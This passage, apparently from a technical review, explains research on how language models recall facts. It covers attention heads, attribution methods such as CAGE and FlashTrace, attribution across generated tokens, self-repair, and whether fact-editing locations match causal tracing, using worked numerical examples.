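Addition alone can't always separate the right answer from similar ones, though. "Lyon", for example, is both French and a city. If the subject head also adds 2.0 to "Lyon", and the relation head promotes cities in general (as the one in Pythia did with Chicago), "Lyon" ties with "Paris" at 3.5. To get the right answer, the model needs either a subject head that favours "Paris" over "Lyon" or a relation head that is specific to capitals.

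### Does the relation select the fact?

Geva and colleagues instead describe extraction as a query, in which the relation information at the answer position selects one attribute from the subject's vector. A single head can do little of this when the subject comes before the relation. In "France has the capital city of", causal masking prevents the model from using "capital" when it computes the vector at "France". So $f(x_{\text{France}})$ is the same whether the relation that follows is capital or currency, and the relation can change what the head takes from "France" only by changing the attention weight.

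Which fact the model retrieves would therefore have to depend on which heads attend to the token. A head that extracts capitals would attend to "France" when the prompt is about the country's capital, and one that extracts currencies would attend to it when the prompt is about the currency. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France", so it could also change the vector at "France" itself.

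A researcher can tell the two accounts apart by keeping the subject fixed and changing the relation. Suppose a head gives "France" a weight of 0.50 and adds 2.0 to the logit for "Paris" in a prompt about the country's capital. If the weight stays at 0.50 in a prompt about its currency, the head still adds about 2.0, as the additive account predicts. If the weight falls to 0.05, the head adds only 0.2, as the selection account predicts. Replacing only the head's query with the one from the other prompt would confirm that the query caused the change. A model can also do both, because the outputs of heads that respond to the relation still add up in the final logits.

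Chughtai and colleagues looked at how much several subject heads attended to Michael Jordan's name as the relation in the prompt changed. One head gave the name a very high attention weight whatever the relation. Another attended to it more when the prompt asked for a country or city, which is selection, but they found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) gives selection a larger role in questions whose answers depend on the year. Changing the relation altered how much different heads attended to the last subject token. The 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation, chosen without using the answer's logits, also causally supported the correct prediction. This is difficult to explain if every subject head works the same way regardless of the question.

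### Turning a head's output back into prompts

Direct logit attribution describes a head's output only through the tokens it promotes. InversionView instead looks for other prompts that give the head almost the same output. If the head's output stays nearly the same when the relation changes but not when the subject does, it carries information about the subject. Formally, for a head output $z$ and a distance measure $D$, the method looks for the set of inputs

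$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the head's output on input $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Searching every possible prompt is impossible, so Huang and colleagues train a second language model to generate likely candidates from $z$. They run each candidate through the original model and keep the ones whose head output is close enough. A person then reads them to see what they have in common.

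They applied this to GPT-2 XL, the smaller of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied. They chose the 25 heads in the upper half of the network that most often contributed to the vector at the answer position across about 1,000 facts. They then inspected these heads' outputs for 200 prompts. When active, six heads almost always carried only information about the relation, and five almost always carried information about the subject. The other 14 varied with the prompt. These groups resemble the relation, subject and mixed heads in Pythia, although the method of finding them was quite different.

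The information that heads carried from the subject was often irrelevant to the question. For a prompt about who owned something, one head's output indicated that the subject was related to audio. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another his nationality or language. Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence among the 25 heads that the relation in the prompt determined which attribute a head extracted. The heads tended to extract the subject's best-known attribute.

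They also offer another explanation for the extraction events that Geva and colleagues reported, which came from the output of a whole attention layer. If some heads in that layer promote attributes of the subject and others promote candidates of the right kind, the right answer can rank highest in their sum even though no single head selected it.

This supports the additive account, with some limits. The second model often generated too few close matches, so Huang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.25, which makes the readings coarser. They report that smaller thresholds showed the same overall pattern. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from 25 heads in one model, since selection may happen in heads they didn't inspect.

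### Relation information in four newer models

The evidence so far comes mostly from older models. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. They asked which internal vectors best reveal the relation between two named entities when the model is about to write the second one.

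They gave each model a sentence with both names replaced by blanks and had it fill them in. Just before the second name, they recorded every attention head's contribution. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to identify the relation. In each round the probe learned five relation types from five examples of each, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

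| Input to the probe | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Combined attention vector | 75.1–86.8% |
| Separate contribution of each head | 89.7–91.1% |
| The part of each head's contribution that came from the last subject token | 64.6–65.3% |

Keeping the heads separate helps, presumably because summing their outputs blurs the differences between them. The part read from the last subject token does much worse, so a good deal of the relation information must come from other positions, which is consistent with relation heads.

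The 65% is still well above chance, but it doesn't show that the relation selects what a head extracts from the subject. The kind of subject can be a clue to the relation, since a star is more likely to have a constellation than to have a child. In this setup, the sentence with the blanks also comes before the subject's name, so the vector at the subject may already hold information about the relation.

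With all 16 relation types and a less restricted set of sentences, the average F1 score was between 67% and 72%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores for individual relations ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Relations with a wider range of possible answers were generally harder to identify.

Popovič and Färber also split the probe's decision by source token, using the same sum over positions as Chughtai and colleagues but with the probe's weights in place of $u_w$. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" and "bridge" scored highly. Popovič and Färber caution that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. A linear probe can detect information in a vector even if the model doesn't use it to choose the next word.

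### Why a head attends where it does

All these methods take the attention weights as given. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic try to explain the weights themselves. They wanted to fill a gap in their feature attribution graphs, which map how internal features influence one another but treat attention as fixed.

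A feature here is a direction in the model's vectors that tends to have a recognizable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Since an attention score multiplies the vector at the current position by the vector at an earlier one, writing both as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this out in full, and in the notation used here the main part is

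$$s_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a} \sum_{b} z_a\, z'_b \left(v_a W_{QK} v_b^{\top}\right) + \text{remaining terms}$$

$z_a$ and $z'_b$ are the strengths of features $a$ and $b$ at the current and earlier positions, and $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their directions. The remaining terms cover constants and what the features don't capture. Suppose "asks for a capital" has strength 2 at the answer position, "country" has strength 3 at "France", and the head's matrix (after the scaling) gives this pair a value of 0.5. The pair then adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3.0$ to the score. If nothing else changes, softmax makes the weight on "France" about 20 times larger relative to every other position.

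Kamath and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" to the end seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the score calculation in 3% to 10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change that many heads, apparently because others compensated. When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

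In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the color of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", but answered "No" when the prompt had "red" instead. They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the banana's color and compared it with the one in the question. Some heads attended from the color word to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model can apparently check a stated fact without first producing the answer, so confirming that Paris is the capital of France may involve a different mechanism from completing "The capital of France is".

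The query–key feature pairs explain an attention score better than an attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these competing scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In models that rotate queries and keys, the distance between tokens also affects the score but doesn't appear as a feature. The list of pairs can also be long. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces this problem by further training a model to use fewer attention connections. In a prompt about the opposite of "large", five query–key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the measured influence from the "large" features to the answer "small". The same analysis of the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*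 (2026) looks for matching query and key features without a sparse autoencoder or any other training.

Explaining attention scores in this way could help settle the dispute over selection. In "France has the capital city of", a large contribution from a pair of features such as "asks for a capital" and "country" would show that the relation directs attention to the subject. If most of the score came from a constant term and a general named-entity feature, the head would attend to "France" whichever relation the prompt contained. Kamath and colleagues found heads with general tendencies like this, toward names and toward correct options in multiple-choice questions, but none of their examples is a plain question about a subject and its attribute.

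## Following dependencies through an answer the model is still writing

Most of the experiments so far stop at the first token of the answer. After "The capital of Malaysia is", that token is "Kuala". Once the model has written it, "Kuala" becomes part of the input, and the model predicts "Lumpur" at the position of "Kuala", with six tokens to attend to instead of five. (Some vocabularies split the name into more pieces, which only makes the chain longer.)

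"Malaysia" can now affect "Lumpur" in two ways. Heads at the position of "Kuala" can attend to "Malaysia" directly. "Malaysia" also helped lead the model to write "Kuala", but a score for "Lumpur" alone counts this indirect effect as coming from "Kuala".

### Multiplying shares back to the prompt

In an invented example, an influence method finds that "Lumpur" depends 0.8 on "Kuala" and 0.2 on "Malaysia", while "Kuala" depends 0.7 on "Malaysia" and 0.3 on "capital". To trace "Lumpur" back to the prompt, we divide the 0.8 that belongs to "Kuala" in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3:

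- Malaysia: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76
- capital: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

The direct shares give "capital" no part in "Lumpur" at all, but after the multiplication it has almost a quarter.

Attention rollout does the same arithmetic across layers and makes similar assumptions. The shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, so the calculation can't represent a token that made "Lumpur" less likely. Influence must also pass through "Kuala" in fixed proportions. The 0.3 for "capital" describes its influence on the model's choice of "Kuala" over every other token, and the multiplication applies the same 0.3 to whatever "Kuala" contributes to the next prediction. That could easily be wrong, because "Kuala" also begins the name of Kuala Terengganu, another Malaysian city, so "capital" may matter more for "Lumpur" than for "Kuala".

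The calculation also assumes that the model itself chose "Kuala". If a user had typed "The capital of Malaysia is Kuala", the model would compute "Lumpur" in the same way, with the same 0.8 and 0.2, but the 0.76 would be meaningless because the user supplied "Kuala". This problem affects *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence back through the earlier turns of conversations that other models or people had written. As a check, the paper repeats its main comparison on conversations in which the model under study wrote every assistant turn. Tracing back turn by turn still did better than scoring the whole conversation in one pass.

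A model that answers in full sentences often restates the question first. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may write "The capital of France is" before "Paris". The text then contains "France" twice, and heads at "is" may attend mostly to the model's own copy. Suppose "Paris" depends 0.6 on the copy of "France", 0.2 on the copy of "capital" and 0.1 on each of the original words. Suppose also that the copy of "France" depends 0.9 on the original "France" and 0.1 on the original "capital", and that the copy of "capital" depends only on the original "capital". Tracing the copies back to the question raises the dependence of "Paris" on the original "France" from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and on the original "capital" from 0.1 to 0.36.

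An attention knockout can also give misleading results when the model restates the question. Blocking attention from "is" to "France" in the question might hardly lower the probability of "Paris", because "is" can still attend to "France" in the restatement. The experimenter has to block attention to both.

### The Attribution Contract

Whether "France" should score 0.10 or 0.64 depends on what the score is meant to explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes that researchers state five choices along with any influence scores. Their initials spell SCOPE:

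- Score: the number that the method explains, such as a token's logit or log-probability.
- Conditioning: what the method holds fixed while it varies the rest of the input.
- Output: a single token, or a longer stretch such as "Kuala Lumpur".
- Process: how the model generates text, usually from left to right, though some models fill in a whole sequence in stages.
- Eligible features: the tokens that can receive a score.

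Another invented example shows how much these choices matter. A model gives "Kuala" a probability of 0.90 and then "Lumpur" 0.99. Replacing "Malaysia" with a neutral filler lowers the probability of "Kuala" to 0.001. If "Kuala" stays in the text anyway, "Lumpur" drops only to 0.95. Replacing "Kuala" with a filler instead lowers "Lumpur" to 0.01. The table gives the resulting falls in log-probability for the settings that Nguyen describes for left-to-right models.

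| Setting | Output | Eligible tokens | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Lumpur | Prompt and "Kuala" | Kuala 4.60, Malaysia 0.04 |
| Prompt-conditioned | Lumpur | Prompt only, with "Kuala" fixed | Malaysia 0.04 |
| Span-level | Kuala Lumpur | Prompt only, with the answer fixed | Malaysia 6.84 |

Nearly all of the 6.84 comes from the first token, so a test of whether the model used the country should score "Kuala" or the whole name, but not "Lumpur" alone.

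The high score for "Kuala" in the first row is correct, since "Kuala" helps to predict "Lumpur". But it doesn't show that "Malaysia" hardly mattered to the answer. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating a high score on the model's own earlier tokens as evidence that the prompt had little influence.

Nguyen gives the example of a summary that contains a false statement. The practitioner scores every earlier token and finds that most of the influence comes from the words just before the error and little from the source document. The document may still have contributed to the error. To find out which passage led to it, the practitioner has to hold the earlier part of the summary fixed and score only the document. Those scores could help the practitioner find a misleading passage, while the scores on the summary's own words would be a reason to consider changing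 how the model generates text.

### How far the choices change the scores

Nguyen tested several of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. The model answered 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the logit of each token the model wrote.

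When every earlier token was eligible, 29% of the total influence (ignoring signs) came from the part of the answer the model had already written. The question accounted for 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) for 10%, and the chat template for 36%, much of it from the start-of-text marker, an attention sink. Excluding the template, the model's own text accounted for about 45% of the influence and the question for about 39%, even though the answers were short.

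Nguyen then held the generated prefix fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt tokens correlated with the old one at 0.63, and on average fewer than three of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. The ranking can change because integrated gradients follow a path from a blank input to the real one. The generated prefix fades in along with the prompt in the first run but is fully present from the start in the second, so the method measures the effect of each prompt token in a different context. Leave-one-out wouldn't have this problem, because it changes only one token at a time.

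Changing the score reordered the prompt tokens about as much:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The last row is surprising, because a token's probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. Their gradients explain the difference. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $P_w$ its probability,

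$$\nabla \log P_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v P_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla P_w = P_w\, \nabla \log P_w$$

At a given input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times $P_w$. This factor is the same for every input token, so gradient times input ranks the tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients add up gradients from many inputs along a path, and $P_w$ usually rises from near 0 to a high value along the way. Suppose the path has two steps, with $P_w$ at 0.01 and then 0.80. Token A contributes 5 and then 1 to the log-probability, for a score of 6, and token B contributes 1 and then 2, for a score of 3. For the probability, A scores 0.05 + 0.80 = 0.85 and B scores 0.01 + 1.60 = 1.61, so B ranks higher.

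But numerical error may explain part of the reordering. In OLMoE, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, and this routing can change abruptly along the path. On 60 of the questions, the scores differed from the actual change in the logit by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. Fixing the routing in advance reduced the median error to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since they beat random orderings for 91% of the predicted tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. They come from one attribution method and one left-to-right model, so other models may divide the influence differently.

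### CAGE: a graph of influence among tokens

The multiplication for "Lumpur" extends to answers of any length. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn it into a general method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). CAGE works with any method that scores earlier tokens:

1. Score all the earlier tokens, in the prompt and in the answer, for each token that the model wrote.
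2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum, so that the shares for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Put the shares in a matrix $A$ and add up the influence along every path back to the prompt.

With the tokens in the order "capital", "Malaysia", "Kuala", "Lumpur", the example gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

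The matrix $A$ holds the direct shares, and $A^2$ holds the shares that pass through one intermediate token. No path here has more than one intermediate token, so $A^3$ is zero. The last row of $A^2$ is 0.24, 0.56, 0, 0, and adding it to the last row of $A$ gives 0.24 for "capital" and 0.76 for "Malaysia". The sum of the powers of $A$ always ends, because no token can depend on a later one.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with what they call row attribution, which ignores the shares on generated tokens and adds up the rest. For "Lumpur", row attribution would give "Malaysia" all the credit and "capital" none. They tested both approaches on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five methods to produce the initial scores.

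One test inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%. Most of the gain came from two methods that replace parts of the text. With integrated gradients, coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on the smaller Llama but fell from 0.160 to 0.151 on the larger one. The measure assumes that every sentence of a problem matters about equally, so any method that spreads influence evenly scores well.

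The deletion tests are better evidence because they measure the effect on the model's output. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, though the average improvements were modest, at 11% to 16%.

All these tests scored whole sentences, not single tokens. They support using the method to trace influence from one written sentence to the next, but they don't measure how well it divides credit among the tokens of a name such as "Kuala Lumpur".

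Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction rather than an account of the model's internal computation. When they kept negative scores and skipped the division by row sums, some values grew very large and others changed sign from one step to the next. They conclude that both restrictions are necessary, but on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, with scores that combine attention and integrated gradients, skipping only the division by row sums did slightly better in the deletion test (0.346 against 0.351, where lower is better).

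Discarding negative scores loses information about tokens that made the answer less likely. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sign. It measures how masking the context changes the log-probability of a fixed response, so a token's score can be positive or negative.

### FlashTrace: longer answers at lower cost

Scoring every earlier token separately for each generated token becomes slow when a model writes thousands of tokens before its answer. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that integrated gradients can take over ten hours for 5,000 generated tokens. Their method, FlashTrace, reduces the work by scoring a whole stretch of text at once.

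Pan and colleagues first measured how much the model's own text hides the prompt's influence. Qwen-3 8B had to find several items scattered through a long document, and it answered correctly both directly and after writing out its reasoning. An existing attribution method assigned about 80% of the influence on the final answer to the written reasoning, and over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. They then ranked only the prompt tokens by their scores. The top 10% contained 26% of the relevant tokens for direct answers, but below 10% after reasoning. A random ranking would put about 10% there, so by this measure the scores after reasoning were useless for finding the source of the answer.

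FlashTrace builds on the transformed value vectors that attention heads pass on. It scores a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$ by how much closer $z$ brings $y$ to its full size:

$$\text{score}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. If $y$ is (3, 1) and $z$ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If $z$ is (−2, 0), the difference is 4 − 6 = −2, and negative differences get a score of 0. Like CAGE, FlashTrace therefore ignores contributions that point in the opposite direction to $y$.

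To score a stretch of text $S$, FlashTrace adds up the vectors at all its positions. The transformed value vector of a source token doesn't depend on which later position attends to it, so one head's contribution from token $j$ to the whole stretch is

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j) = f(x_j) \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}$$

If three positions give "France" weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, FlashTrace adds the weights and multiplies the vector by 0.6 once. The amount of computation then grows with the length of the context, rather than with that length times the length of the stretch. A possible drawback of adding the vectors is that contributions pointing in opposite directions at different positions would cancel out.

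The method then works backwards from the final answer, scoring each earlier token by its influence on that answer. The reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores, become the new target, and the method scores the tokens before them. Each round moves more of the influence back to the prompt. Pan and colleagues report that the method is more than 130 times faster than existing methods and does better in deletion tests on document search, mathematics and multi-step questions. One extra round was enough to improve the scores.

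They also say that their scores measure how much of a token's content reaches the target, not its direct causal effect. They rely on deletion tests to show that the scores predict causal importance.

A few rounds can still miss influence that travels along many weak paths. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Tracing the Evidence*, a study of models that answer questions about images. In one example, the relevant patch of an image ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by the sum over all paths. Their sum has the same form as the one in CAGE, with an extra factor that can give longer paths less weight.

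### From the prompt to the model's own text

In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) measured how the relative influence of the prompt and the generated text changes as an answer grows. They sampled five continuations from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for each of 40 questions. For each generated token, they separately added up the influence of internal features at positions in the question and at positions in the answer so far.

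The question influenced the early tokens more than the model's own text did. Their influence was about equal around the 25th token, and by the 30th the model's own text accounted for about 55% and the question about 45%.

This gradual shift doesn't mean the model had stopped using the question. By the 30th token, the model had already generated 29 tokens, probably many more than the question contained. If a question had 12 tokens, each of them would still have about 3.8% of the influence on average, compared with 1.9% for each generated token.

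Cho and colleagues found the features with transcoders, networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs, and counted each feature at the position where it was active. Some of the shift may therefore come from information in the question that attention had already moved to positions in the answer.

### Earlier answers that prevent repetition

In one of Walker and Ewetz's tests, a model had to list three facts from its prompt. CAGE attributed some of the influence on the second and third facts to the sentence containing the first, even though that sentence wasn't the source of either. Walker and Ewetz suggest that the model was keeping track of what it had already listed.

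In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) examined the mechanism in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their prompts asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For example, Llama continued "List three cities from China:" with Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They analyzed only lists with three correct answers, which for Llama meant 122 of 168 countries but about one artist in eight.

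Causal tracing was run with noise on the subject and, separately, on the earlier answers. In both cases, restoring the most important parts of the original computation raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. By this measure, the earlier answer "Beijing" mattered about as much to producing "Shanghai" as the subject "China" did.

Yan and Jia then converted the outputs of attention and MLPs into logits at each layer and tracked which tokens the attention outputs came from. In the middle layers, attention mainly carried the subject to the last position. From there on, the MLPs raised the logits of all three cities, including any the model had already listed. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered those answers' logits, and the MLPs lowered them further.

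Invented logits show how this can produce a large influence score:

| | Beijing | Shanghai | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before suppression | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Probability among the three | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Logit after suppression | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Probability among the three | 4% | 71% | 26% |

Attending to "Beijing" makes "Shanghai" about six times more likely without changing its logit. Its influence on "Shanghai" is therefore 1.8 if measured by log-probability and zero if measured by logit. A contrastive score is 5 when the foil is "Beijing" and zero when it is "Guangzhou". Attending to "Beijing" keeps the model from repeating it, but in this example does not help identify Shanghai as a Chinese city.

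In the real models, the earlier answers also helped to promote new ones, though less than the subject did. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the earlier answers, the MLPs raised the logits of the new answers less. This may be because "Beijing" is itself a clue that the list is about Chinese cities. Yan and Jia suggest instead that the model reuses work from the previous step, when it had already promoted all three answers.

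In these results, MLPs at the last position also play a larger role than in Geva and colleagues' account of extraction by attention. Attention to the subject promoted the answers to some extent in the lists of cities, but much less in the lists of songs and films. Yan and Jia used one prompt template per model and dataset, and they caution that converting early layers' outputs into logits can be unreliable. They also couldn't tell whether the model was recalling a fact from its weights or amplifying one that the vectors already contained.

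## Whether a fact has one location and one route

The positions and layers that mattered for "Paris" suggest a route through the model in which early MLPs enrich the vector at "France" and attention later carries the answer to "is". Patching and knockout experiments only show what happens when someone changes one part of the computation, so they don't establish that the fact is stored in those MLPs or that the model has no other way to reach it. A model with several ways of producing "Paris" could give much the same results as a model with one.

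Hochman and colleagues searched for such alternatives in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a one-token answer. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

### Locking and isolating layers

The vectors at "Angela Merkel" normally change at every layer. To lock them at layer 9, the experimenter copies the output of layer 9 at those positions into every higher layer. The model still computes the vectors at "is" as usual, but any head there that attends to "Angela Merkel" above layer 9 gets the layer-9 version. If the model still answers "German", the subject needed no processing after layer 9.

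Hochman and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which this works. Counting from 0, it was on average layer 4.61 in Llama, about a sixth of the way up, and layer 7.97 in Qwen, about a quarter of the way up. For some facts it was layer 15 or 20. The test only requires "German" to remain the most likely token, so its probability may have fallen.

The isolating operation then identifies which of the layers up to that point are necessary. It uses a second prompt of the same form with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Suppose the candidate path consists of layers 4 and 8. The experimenter feeds the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. In the skipped layers, the subject's positions hold the vectors from the Bill Gates run, so a head that attends to them gets information about the wrong person.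 If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers aren't necessary.

The search tries the longest jump first. In the Merkel example, the subject is complete after layer 9. A jump from the embeddings to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so the search falls back to layer 4, which works. The next jump reaches layer 8. The search stops when the subject needs no more processing. The result is called a minimal path because removing any of its layers would lose the answer.

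| Average over facts, unless marked % | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary path: last layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary path: steps, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Alternative path: last layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: steps, including the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

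The evidence for skipping is much stronger in Qwen than in Llama, where two thirds of primary paths use every layer up to their last and the average path skips only 0.7 of a layer. But in both models the great majority of paths contain several layers, so usually no single layer turns "Angela Merkel" into "German".

The finished vector also doesn't always produce the answer by itself. Locking leaves the original vectors in place in the lower layers, where heads at later positions can still read them. When Hochman and colleagues replaced these lower-layer vectors with the Bill Gates vectors and kept only the finished Merkel vector above, Llama lost the right answer for 44.5% of primary paths and Qwen for 56.05%. Later positions apparently read from the subject before its vector is finished. In about 15% of all paths, they had to read it as early as layer 0, where the model is very unlikely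 to have worked out "German" yet. Enrichment and extraction therefore overlap more than the three-step account suggests.

Most of these prompts also put the relation before the name, so the relation may already have shaped the vector at "Merkel". Hochman and colleagues compared them with prompts in the opposite order and found no strong trend, but they had only a few of those.

### What the alternative paths show

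To find the alternative paths, Hochman and colleagues ran the same search without requiring it to finish by the layer where the subject is normally complete. They also joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. This produced at least one more working path for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Because the search tries only a few of the possible combinations, they consider their count a lower bound.

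The layer at which an alternative path ends depends partly on the method. In a variant of the experiment, the skipped layers received the latest Merkel vector instead of the Bill Gates vector. The number of steps hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information about Bill Gates makes the model finish earlier.

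They also caution that the model may not use these paths in normal runs. The search sends a barely processed "Angela Merkel" into layers that would normally receive a vector already containing the answer. A layer that can produce the answer from this unusual input may contribute nothing in a normal run, and the backup paths could be remnants of training. A dependency map can therefore be right about the route the model took, even if other routes were available.

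### Self-repair

Redundancy causes more trouble for knockout when components change their output to compensate for a missing one, an effect called self-repair. Hochman and colleagues cite two early reports of self-repair. Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over a task only when the heads that normally do it are disabled, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) named the broader pattern the hydra effect. A backup head's output changes because its input lacks the main head's contribution, so no component has to detect the damage.

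In an invented example, "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only candidates. The logit of "Paris" is 4.0 higher than that of "Lyon", and one head supplies 3.0 of that lead. When the experimenter removes the head, a backup head restores 70% of that 3.0.

| | Main head | Backup head | Lead of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| Main head removed, backup frozen | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
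| Main head removed, backup active | 0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 95.7% |

Knocking out the head lowers the probability by only 2.6% in relative terms, even though the head supplied three quarters of the lead. Without the backup, it would have fallen by 25.6%. A small effect shows that the model didn't need the head in this test, but not that the head was irrelevant in the original run.

Freezing the other components at their original values, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention patterns, prevents them from compensating for a removed head. This measures what the head contributed, whereas an ordinary knockout measures how well the model performs without it. Removing the main head and the suspected backup together would reveal the redundancy directly, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of heads, and a model with 1,024 heads has over half a million pairs.

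### Editing a fact somewhere else

If a fact had one location, that should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they developed ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Lyon" for the capital of France. They chose the layer from the average results of causal tracing, and the default for GPT-J is layer 6.

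Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one by restoring MLP outputs over five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored the edit by

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(\text{new answer}) - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}$$

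An edit that raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.01 to 0.95 scores 0.95, and a perfect edit scores 1.

For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the layers people usually edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

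ROME leaves little variation to explain, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

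Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where the vectors carry information during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can alter the output. Because every layer adds to a running sum, a strong enough edit at layer 6 might override what layers 16 to 20 contribute. They still accept the evidence from tracing that MLPs at the last subject token play a part in recall, but they reject using a successful edit to confirm a fact's location.

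Hochman and colleagues suggest another explanation. If the subject has to pass through several necessary layers, an edit at any of them could change the answer, wherever the fact is stored. They didn't test this by editing, and the explanation doesn't easily account for the successful edits at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. That layer is far above the point where Llama and Qwen normally stop using the subject, so overriding probably plays some part.

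### Early MLPs or early attention

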